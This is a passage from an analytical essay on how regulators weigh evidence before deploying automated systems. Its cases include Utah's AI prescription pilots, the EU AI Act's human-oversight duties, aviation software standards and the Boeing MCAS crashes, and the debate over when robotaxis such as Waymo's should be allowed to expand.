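Accounts of these phases differ. Nonalgorithmic reports that the first 250 reviews apply to each group of medicines, which would greatly increase the number of checks. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors will sample only 10% of cases in the second phase, which would mean far fewer checks. The state should publicly clarify how many checks it requires, because that number is the main safeguard.

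During the first five months, when doctors still approved every prescription, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor to review them agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two supported renewal.

The 97% figure overstates the software's performance, because a second opinion given only when the first doctor objects can raise the agreement rate but never lower it. In a fair test, the company would also send a second doctor some of the cases that the first had approved. Even 91% is hard to interpret. If 95 of every 100 requests are appropriate, software that approves everything will agree with doctors 95% of the time and miss every dangerous request. It would be more useful to know how many unsuitable requests the software received and how many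 it caught.

When the software declined to renew, doctors agreed 69% of the time and called the other 31% of refusals overly cautious. Excess caution is the safer kind of error, but the company told Fierce Healthcare that it can tune the system to approve more. The earlier reviews would then be of a different system.

About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that there had been no serious safety incidents and that there was no robust evidence of benefit yet. An outside team that deliberately tried to misuse the system found weaknesses. According to company data cited by Nonalgorithmic, the service had received 2,317 requests by the end of September, and the AI had completed fewer than 600. If none of 600 renewals caused harm, the zero-failure formula rules out only harm rates above about one in 200,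 and only if somebody would have noticed the harm.

Later checks would be slow to reveal a rare error. Suppose the system handles 500 renewals a month and makes one dangerous mistake in every 1,000. Doctors who review 10% of the renewals would see such a mistake about once every 20 months.

Most of the opposition came from doctors. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that officials vet each company's safety plan in detail and that a 2024 law lets them waive specific rules for a limited trial. The pilot continued, but the state began an outside evaluation and has since dropped two drugs from the list. The FDA signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*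 (2026).

Utah approved three more medical pilot programs in October 2026. In one of them, an app from Nolla Health scores photographs of a patient's face and prescribes acne creams, including first prescriptions. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that doctors approve the prescriptions for the first 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, doctors review the prescriptions weekly, after they are issued, and from then on they check at least 10% each month.

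According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), Nolla can advance to the next phase only if the software and the doctors agree at least 95% of the time and the software misses no "hard stops", meaning patients who must not have the drug. These conditions are better than only requiring a certain number of patients, because they define a failure. But if only five of the first 100 patients have a hard stop, catching all five rules out only miss rates above 45%. The state could have the company add invented patients with hard stops until the test can rule out much lower miss rates.

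### Updates that the regulator approves in advance

The IDx-DR trial tested one fixed version of the software. If the developer retrains it, the results no longer fully apply, just as the miles a car drove before a software update become weaker evidence of its reliability. Requiring a new application for each update would delay improvements, but allowing unrestricted updates would make the original approval almost meaningless.

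A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the FDA with its first application. According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan describes the intended changes and how they will be developed and tested, and includes an assessment of their effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new application for each, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

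Suppose a manufacturer of retinal software wants to support a second camera. Its plan might require 1,000 new patients photographed with both cameras, a sensitivity no more than two percentage points below the original, and separate results for people with cataracts. If the update does not meet all of these requirements, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. The manufacturer also cannot use the plan to add glaucoma detection, because that would be a new medical purpose.

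This approach works well because the manufacturer commits to the tests before it knows the results. It works less well for faults that nobody has thought of. An update might improve average performance while harming a small group of patients that the plan did not mention, so monitoring after release is still necessary.

### Article 14 and the duty to oversee

The European Union's AI Act also covers the person who supervises the software. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate, the person must be able to:

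- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that leaves it in a safe state.

A separate article requires the hospital, or whoever else uses the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

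Few laws name over-reliance, as Article 14 does, but awareness is a weak defence against it. The drivers on the test track had heard about the system's limits, and more than a quarter still hit the obstacle. A developer could satisfy the article's wording with a warning in the manual. The article would do more if the authorities treated "effectively" as a claim to test, by adding known errors to a sample of cases and counting how many the overseers catch.

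These duties were due to apply to some systems from August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July delayed them until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as many medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, gives the new dates. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own safety laws, but the European Commission must take it into account when it writes new AI rules under those laws.

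### How aviation matches rigour to severity

Aircraft engineers begin with the worst thing that a failure could do. For failures that could destroy the aircraft, they face the target of 10^-9 per flight hour, which no amount of testing can demonstrate. So the authorities ask for evidence about how the developer wrote and checked the software. The main standard, DO-178C, has five levels:

| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives to meet | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
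|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Each condition must be shown to affect the decision by itself |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | 69 | Every decision must go both ways |
| C | Major: much smaller safety margins or a heavier workload | 62 | Every statement must run |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | No requirement |

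Level A also requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose software allows reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground, the wheels are turning and the pilot has pulled a lever. Engineers must test at least four of the eight possible combinations, one with all three conditions true and three with only one condition false, a different one each time. If the software allows reverse thrust in the first test and blocks it in the other three, the tests have shown that each condition affects the outcome. At the higher levels, someone other than the programmer must also check more of the work.

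All of this gives the authorities reason to believe that the software meets its written requirements and does nothing else, but it does not measure a failure rate and cannot show that the requirements are right.

Machine learning fits this scheme badly. A neural network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers learned from training data, while its code may consist of a few multiplication routines. Testing the network on a single image can execute every statement in that code, yet show almost nothing about how the network will handle the next image. Engineers also cannot trace a written requirement such as "recognise a runway" to particular lines of code.

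The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed "learning assurance" to fill the gap. The developer defines the conditions in which the model will operate and shows that the data cover them completely and in realistic proportions. The developer also keeps the test data separate from the training data, estimates how well the model will perform on new inputs, and repeats the checks on the aircraft's computer. The model stops learning before it enters service. In November 2025, EASA published a first set of draft specifications along these lines. They cover AI that assists people or works in a team with them, but not yet systems that act on their own.

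### The response that Boeing assumed

The level of rigour depends on the rated severity, which often depends on what engineers expect the pilot to do. Relying on that expectation can have fatal results, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The software involved, known as MCAS, followed a few fixed rules and was not AI.

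MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Boeing had considered an unintended activation and rated it "major" in normal flight, two steps below "catastrophic". In choosing this rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds, correct it with switches on the control column and, if necessary, cut power to the motor that moves the tail. A higher rating would have made relying on a single sensor much harder to justify.

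The NTSB reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of pilots' responses had left out the other effects of a failed sensor. On the real flights, the control column shook and several warnings appeared at once, including false ones about speed and altitude. The pilots had to work out which problem was urgent. Those in the first crash did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of the manual. A US House committee later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

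The redesigned system compares both sensors, activates only once for each event, and cannot push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. These changes make safety depend less on how the pilots respond. Pilots must also train for the failure in a simulator, which is meant to improve that response.

### Why airliners keep two pilots

Manufacturers and some airlines want to fly with fewer pilots. One proposal keeps two pilots for take-off and landing but lets one rest during the cruise. A more ambitious proposal has only one pilot for the whole flight. EASA studied both and concluded that equivalent safety between one pilot and two "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits (quoted in AIN, 2025). It reached the same conclusion about letting one pilot rest during the cruise.

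AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists incapacity, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking between pilots among the unsolved problems. Doctors have traditionally used a rule of thumb that pilots may fly in a two-person crew if their risk of sudden incapacity is below 1% a year, or about one in a million per hour. If a tenth of the flight is critical, and the other pilot fails to take over in one of 100 critical cases, the risk of a crash from incapacity is about 10^-9 per hour. With a single pilot and no system that can land the aircraft, every incapacity ends in a crash, so the risk is about a thousand times higher.

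EASA found that nobody had shown flying with a single pilot to be as safe as the present two-pilot arrangement. The title of AFM's article overstates this finding, since EASA did not show that a single pilot is too dangerous. AIN reports that EASA wants more research and new technology before moving forward. A cockpit that could monitor the pilot's health, detect mistakes and land by itself might change EASA's conclusion. The second pilot stays until someone demonstrates that, so the people who want to remove the human have to supply the proof.

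### What carries over to cars

Boeing's mistake is the most direct warning for carmakers, who also assign lower ratings to faults that a driver can easily control. A professional crew with simulator training did not respond as Boeing expected, and an ordinary motorist is less prepared. When a safety argument relies on the driver to correct a fault, the manufacturer should test ordinary owners on that fault, with every alarm that would accompany it, and report how many fail to respond in time.

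Road regulators could also borrow the FDA's practice of agreeing on plans for software updates in advance. American law lets Waymo change its driving software without approval, and its August 2025 release led some cars to drive past stopped school buses. Such a plan could have required every release to pass a fixed set of school-bus scenarios. These tests would have caught the fault only if the scenarios resembled the situations in which the cars failed.

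Most of medicine's human check does not transfer to driving, because doctors have time that drivers lack. But remote assistants also have time when the car is standing still, so the radiologists' errors are relevant to them. A company could test whether its assistants accept the software's proposals too readily by hiding the proposal for a sample of requests and comparing the answers.

An unnecessary override also usually does more harm in medicine than in driving. A doctor who rejects a correct diagnosis introduces an error that may harm the patient, whereas a driver who brakes for a hazard the car had already detected usually loses only a few seconds. So at the same level of software accuracy, a human check can be harmful in a clinic but worth keeping in a car, provided the driver is still paying attention.

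A driverless car could meet EASA's standard of proof more easily than a single-pilot airliner could, because two-pilot airline flying is already extremely safe and human driving is not. Cars can also usually stop when something fails. These differences justify requiring less evidence for each mile of driving, but they do not excuse stops that block an ambulance.

Road deaths are too rare for a randomised trial of them to be practical, which is also why the mileage figures are so large, but trials of more frequent events are feasible. Most companies release updates gradually, and they can choose at random which cars receive an update first. Suppose the old and new versions each meet 1,000 stopped school buses, and the new version passes ten of them illegally while the old one passes none. If the versions were equally good, a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 500 trials.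 The company could then withdraw the update while half of its cars were still running the old software.

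## Should deployment wait for proof?

No developer can drive 275 million miles without a death before releasing its cars, so a regulator who requires that proof in effect bans them. But if regulators require no proof, everyone on the street is exposed to a risk that nobody has measured. Most of the disagreement is about what to require between these extremes, and who should bear the risk while the evidence is collected.

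### The case for delay

The argument for waiting has five premises:

1. Severe harm is irreversible. A company can repair its software, but it cannot bring back someone its car has killed.
2. Other road users have not consented. The passenger chose the robotaxi, but the pedestrian crossing in front of it did not.
3. Developers gain from early release. They earn fares and attract investors, while strangers bear part of the risk.
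4. One software fault can affect a whole fleet. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.
5. Nobody knows how reliable a system is until someone has shown it.

The conclusion is that the developer should show that the system is safe before it drives among the public.

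Each premise is broadly true, but some also count against delay. Deaths caused by human drivers while a safer car is awaiting approval are irreversible too, and those victims did not consent either. A shared fault can spread through a fleet overnight, but so can a repair, whereas nobody can correct every human driver at once. The fifth premise shows only that the car's safety is unknown, so the car might be much safer than a human driver.

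The argument for waiting therefore also depends on the premise that whoever introduces a new risk should have to prove it is acceptable. Medicine and aviation largely accept this, even though patients can die while a useful treatment is still being tested. Opponents of delay reply that ordinary driving is already so dangerous that the status quo should not count as the safe choice.

### "Prove it before you deploy it"

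In July 2026, after robotaxis had blocked San Francisco's streets for the second time in seven months, Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary, "Prove it before you deploy it." The letter, which EVwire quotes, then says that companies "must demonstrate major event operational readiness through testing and exercises" before they deploy.

Lurie proposed four tests, each in response to recent failures. Most of the details come from CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*.

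| What a company would have to show | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|
| It can clear disabled cars from traffic lanes | On 4 July, tow trucks got stuck in the same traffic, and some removals took three to four hours |
| It can change routes and service during an emergency | Robotaxis struggled with the crowds despite advance planning and a virtual boundary around the event |
| It shares live data with local agencies | Waymo would not tell a city hearing how long stalled cars had obstructed traffic in the December blackout |
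| It can handle surges in traffic and demand | In the blackout, requests for remote help outran the staff |

He also wants a working override. His letter mentioned reports that the manual controls meant for police and firefighters failed on 4 July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

These are reasonable things to prove in advance because a company can test them in a few days, which is too short a time to prove a low death rate. It could disable 20 cars in a closed-off district, cut their network connection and time how long its crews take to remove them. No exercise can reproduce a crowd of 100,000 people, but a company that fails a small exercise is not ready for a crowd that size.

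Waymo replied that it had successfully supported World Cup games, the Super Bowl and the NBA All-Star Weekend, and would keep working with city agencies, according to SFist's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026). It neither accepted nor disputed the tests in that statement. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule, three successes would support only an 80% chance that the next event goes well, even if the 4 July failure is left out.

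Lurie seems to have stopped short of asking for a ban during major events. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies transport, told ABC7 San Francisco that such a restriction could work briefly but not permanently, because janitors still have to get home at night and emergency-room technicians still have to get to the hospital.

Lurie, who cannot impose these tests himself, is also backing a federal bill on how robotaxis perform in emergencies, according to News Anyway. Meanwhile, on 14 August, California's Public Utilities Commission approved the expansion of Waymo's paid driverless service to more of Northern and Southern California. San Diego's transit agency had protested that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks, as they had blocked streets in the blackout.

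The commission's staff ruled that the protest was outside the scope of their review, which covered Waymo's passenger safety plan, and that safe driving on public roads was a matter for the DMV. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026) records that the DMV had approved the larger area in November 2025, a month before the blackout, so San Diego's objection came too late to affect that approval. When the commission's staff asked Waymo in May how it protects people during major disruptions, Waymo described its response teams and procedures, which is much weaker evidence than an exercise would have been.

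### The case against delay

Kalra and Groves made the best-known case against waiting in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report. They compared releasing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

The core of their model is simple. If a country would otherwise have D road deaths in a year, automated cars drive a share s of the miles, and their death rate is lower by a fraction r, the lives saved that year are roughly

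D × s × r

Automated cars save more lives as they drive a larger share of miles and become safer. If there would otherwise be 40,000 deaths a year, automated cars that drive 1% of the miles and are 10% safer than ordinary cars would save 40 lives a year, rising to 28,800 if they drove 80% of the miles and were 90% safer. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a fuller model that also lets users vary the growth of travel, the safety of ordinary cars, how automation affects the amount people travel, and whether older automated cars can receive later improvements.

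The two researchers ran 500 possible futures. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them:

| | Early release | Delayed release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% safer than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Year the cars become nearly perfect (about 90% safer) | 2035 | 2040 |
| Time until they drive 80% of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
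| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this comparison, waiting led to 520,000 more deaths than early release. Early release saved more lives over the first 15 years in nearly all the scenarios. Over the longer term, waiting never led to fewer deaths, and at best led to about the same number.

In a rough calculation, nearly all the advantage of early release comes from people starting to switch 20 years sooner, and very little from the cars improving faster. If deaths without automation stay at 40,000 a year and adoption and safety both rise in a straight line, early release saves about 840,000 lives by 2070 and delayed release about 430,000. Only 57,000 of the 840,000 are saved in the first 15 years, while the cars are still few and improving. If the early cars took until 2040 to become 90% safer, early release would still save about 820,000.

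The number of lives lost by waiting therefore depends mostly on how long a demand for proof would delay adoption. In the same rough calculation, delaying the whole process by one year leads to about 29,000 more deaths by 2070. That is still a lot, but far fewer than half a million, and the number would be smaller if people adopt safer cars faster, as RAND assumes they would.

Stopping a small fleet would do much less immediate harm. Waymo drove about 100 million rider-only miles in the first half of 2026, or about 200 million a year at that pace. Going by its published injury rates, halting the service for a year would lead to roughly 600 more injury crashes. But at the national rate, human drivers would cause fewer than three deaths over those 200 million miles. The very large figures in this debate come from assumptions about future growth.

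### The premise that safety is known

The model assumes that the cars are 10% safer on the day of release. Kalra and Groves state that it doesn't predict safety or adoption and only calculates the consequences of the user's assumptions. When asked how regulators would decide that the cars were safer than humans, Kalra answered, "No one yet knows how we will demonstrate that level of safety" (Consumer Watchdog, *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*). Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) point to a more basic problem, the lack of a standard definition of safety to measure.

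Releasing automated cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers is a sensible goal, but regulators could not apply it as an entry test. By the formula for showing an improvement over human drivers, a fleet that is 10% safer would need to drive about 51 billion miles to demonstrate it from deaths, whereas one that is 90% safer would usually pass the 275-million-mile test. Regulators could therefore recognise a much safer car long before they could tell whether a car was slightly better or slightly worse than a human driver.

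The model also leaves out hacking and the public's reaction to crashes. Kalra warned that a backlash against even a relatively safe car could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths of all. She thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, which is more cautious than the report's main result. Her husband was then president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles. RAND disclosed this, said he had no influence on the work, and had the report peer reviewed.

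### How evidence changes the choice

Suppose automated cars drive 5% of the miles in a country with 40,000 road deaths a year. Human drivers would cause 2,000 deaths a year over those miles. Automated cars that are 10% safer than human drivers would prevent 200 of those deaths, while cars that are 20% more dangerous would add 400.

A regulator who thinks the cars are safer with probability p, and who treats these as the only two possibilities, should expect release to save this many lives a year:

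200p − 400(1 − p) = 600p − 400

The result is positive only if p is above two-thirds. At 60% confidence, she should expect 40 additional deaths a year, so she would be right to wait even though she believes the cars are probably safer.

Now suppose she first sees the results of a test in which human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes. At Waymo's benchmark, that is about 27 million miles. The safer car would have 90 such crashes on average and the worse one 120. If death rates differ in the same proportion as injury rates, Bayesian inference gives these results:

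| Injury crashes in the test | Her confidence that the cars are safer | Expected effect of release, per year |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 60% | 40 more deaths |
| 95 | 96% | 170 fewer deaths |
| 100 | 84% | 100 fewer deaths |
| 105 | 55% | 70 more deaths |
| 110 | 22% | 270 more deaths |

After a result of 95, each further year of delay leads to about 170 more deaths, and insisting on proof from deaths would be a serious mistake. Deaths would give her much weaker evidence. A test ten times as long, with no deaths in 275 million miles, would raise her confidence only from 60% to 79%.

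The weak point is the assumed link between injuries and deaths. If the regulator doubts that link, she should give less weight to the injury results and more to the investigations of individual crashes.

### How much safer do people want the cars to be?

The public may not accept a self-driving car that is only slightly safer than a human driver. Liu, Yang and Xu surveyed 499 people for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019). They asked some respondents whether various levels of traffic risk were acceptable for self-driving cars, and asked others about human-driven cars. They then compared the risk levels that equal shares of the two groups accepted.

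As Koopman and Widen (2024) summarise the result in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, people might tolerate self-driving cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but only a hundredfold improvement would be broadly acceptable. Four to five times as safe means a 75% to 80% lower risk, which is close to RAND's middle threshold and to the fall in injuries that Waymo reports. A hundredfold improvement means a 99% lower risk, which is stricter than the standard RAND called nearly perfect.

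These multiples come from curves fitted to people's judgements of very small risks, and few people have a firm sense of how one death in ten million differs from one in a billion. Opinions may also change once people have ridden in the cars or shared the road with them. Surveys like this are more useful for predicting a backlash than for setting a legal standard. If regulators held back a car that was five times as safe until it was a hundred times as safe, many people would die in crashes it could have prevented.

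### Who bears the risk

A lower total can hide a higher risk for some people. Here is one way in which the cars in the example could be 10% safer:

| Deaths per year on the same miles | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 1,600 | 1,300 |
| Pedestrians | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,800 |

The cars save 200 lives, but pedestrians, who never chose to ride in them, are 25% more likely to die. Children could also face more risk while total deaths fall, because their deaths are a small part of the total. Koopman and Widen note that a 2020 report for the European Commission recommended that no category of road user face more risk, even if the overall risk falls.

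That principle is attractive but hard to apply strictly. If pedestrians account for a fifth of deaths, showing that the cars don't endanger them more than human drivers do takes about five times as many miles as the same test for all road users, or almost 1.4 billion miles. For smaller groups, such as children getting off buses, no fleet could ever drive far enough. Regulators would have to rely on scenario tests and counts of close calls. Waymo's record suggests that pedestrians have benefited more than most, but it includes too few collisions with cyclists to show whether cyclists have too.

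Delay also distributes risk unfairly. Pedestrians remain exposed to drunk drivers, and people who can't drive go without a service they want. The 29 submissions supporting Waymo's expansion in California included some from Mothers Against Drunk Driving and organisations for blind people. Their support shows that people outside the industry also lose something when regulators wait, though it isn't evidence that the cars are safe.

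Releasing a car before it is as safe as a human driver, so that it can learn, would put people on the road today at additional risk for the benefit of people in the future. Kalra and Groves avoid this problem by starting with cars that are 10% safer than human drivers, but a regulator who wrongly believes a car meets that standard may impose the additional risk without knowing it.

### Is "safer than a human" enough?

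Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, argue that being safer than a human driver is necessary but not sufficient, partly because the comparison is easy to get wrong. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest, so the choice of roads alone can create or hide a large difference between automated and human drivers.

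A better result in the comparison can also come from a technology other than the automation. Suppose a new automated car has 10% fewer fatal crashes than the average car only because it has automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The automation itself could still be making the car more dangerous. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy". They cite an analysis of one driver-assistance feature in which early users had an estimated crash rate 11% higher with the feature on than with it off.

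Their other main objection concerns blame. Courts judge a driver by what happened in the particular crash, and "someone who saves 1000 lives does not get a coupon for one free homicide". If a robotaxi kills someone by running a red light, they argued, the company should not be able to excuse it by pointing to a good average safety record. Less than two years before San Francisco's blackout, they also warned that a single event, such as a power cut affecting traffic signals, could disrupt hundreds of cars at once and make forecasts that assume failures are independent useless.

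They would therefore require all of the following conditions to be met. The car should do better than human drivers in comparable conditions, shift no risk onto vulnerable groups, almost never drive negligently and meet industry safety standards. No single behaviour should pose an unreasonable risk, and the company should be open about its failures and accountable for them.

Defenders of the simpler test can reply that every added condition may delay deployment, and that delay also kills people. If a car halves road deaths but occasionally runs a red light, keeping it off the road until it never does so would lead to more deaths than the red lights would. If the conditions have no numerical thresholds, opponents can always find another reason to refuse deployment. The paper's most striking hypothetical, in which deaths fall by half but every victim is a child at a school bus, is also probably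 too specific to be likely, as the paper acknowledges.

These replies rebut the case for requiring the whole list before any release, but not the narrower claim that a good average doesn't excuse a known fault the company could repair or avoid. Koopman and Widen's negligence test also doesn't require a ban, since a court can hold the manufacturer liable while the cars stay in service.

California took a similar view when it barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026, though the company's city service continued. The DMV acted because the cars had repeatedly entered zones with workers and machinery, its spokesman said in Sega's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026). According to The Straits Times, Waymo says that it has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Soha's *Taxi tự lái Waymo bị cấm chạy trên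 cao tốc* (2026) reports that Waymo must show its cars can detect and avoid construction zones and follow police signals before they can return to the freeways.

Future federal rules could combine the two approaches. In *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, Tsipursky (2026) reports that NHTSA is speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles. He wants the standards to test both how well a car drives and how it behaves when the ordinary rules no longer apply, including what a remote helper may authorise.

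### Staged deployment as a middle course

Staged deployment lets a company start small and expand only when the evidence supports it. California's permits already work roughly this way, although they don't require fleets to meet a specific crash rate. A stronger version would limit exposure, set stopping rules in advance and let an independent reviewer decide whether to expand.

Limiting how far unproven cars drive limits the harm done while gathering evidence. If the cars that are either 10% safer or 20% worse turn out to be worse, driving only the 27 million miles of the test will cause about 20 more injury crashes than human drivers would and, at the American death rate, an average of 0.06 additional deaths. If the same cars drove 5% of the country's miles, they would add 400 deaths in a year.

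A stopping rule sets out which results would allow the fleet to grow. For example, the regulator might allow growth only if the fleet has no more than 100 injury crashes over the 27 million miles. Cars that are 10% safer would pass about 87% of the time, and cars that are 20% worse would pass less than 4% of the time. The regulator should fix the limit before the stage begins. Otherwise, a company with 104 crashes could argue that four of them were someone else's fault and shouldn't count.

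Faults that have not yet hurt anyone need their own rule. When Waymo returned to freeways in June 2026, the DMV could have required it to suspend freeway service if its cars entered closed lanes twice more. There were at least eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November, so the rule would probably have stopped freeway driving before three Waymo cars drove into the roadworks near Burlingame.

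The reviewer has to be independent of the company and able to inspect crash reports and video, check how the company classified each event, and refuse to approve the next stage. The reviewer's responsibilities also have to be broad enough. In San Diego, two agencies reviewed the same expansion, but neither had to decide whether stalled cars would block the trolleys.

This arrangement addresses much of the case for delay. Few people face the risk while it is uncertain, a shared fault reaches fewer cars, and the developer does not judge its own results. It also meets the main objection to delay, because people can start using the cars years before anyone could prove a low death rate. But each stage has to end promptly once the evidence is in, because prolonging it after a good result does the same harm as any other delay.

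A small deployment can't reveal problems that appear only at scale. Waymo's confirmation checks at dark traffic signals, for example, caused a backlog only once the fleet had grown. Before each expansion, the company should therefore rehearse an emergency at the scale of the next stage, the most useful part of Lurie's proposal.

Staged deployment exposes people to risk without their consent. Medical researchers can usually ask each patient, but a company can't ask everyone who crosses the road. The nearest substitutes are approval by officials who answer to the people exposed, public notice, published results and compensation for anyone who is hurt. Staged deployment becomes an experiment on the public if it lacks these, if the company could have learned as much on a track or with a safety driver aboard, or if no result would have stopped the company from expanding.

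Local officials could have a limited say without a veto over the whole service. Koopman and Widen ask whether cities should be able to keep automated cars out of places such as active school zones. Austin's school district requested a pause in service around its buses. A permit could also have made that pause a condition of the early stages, which would have meant losing a few hours' service on school days.
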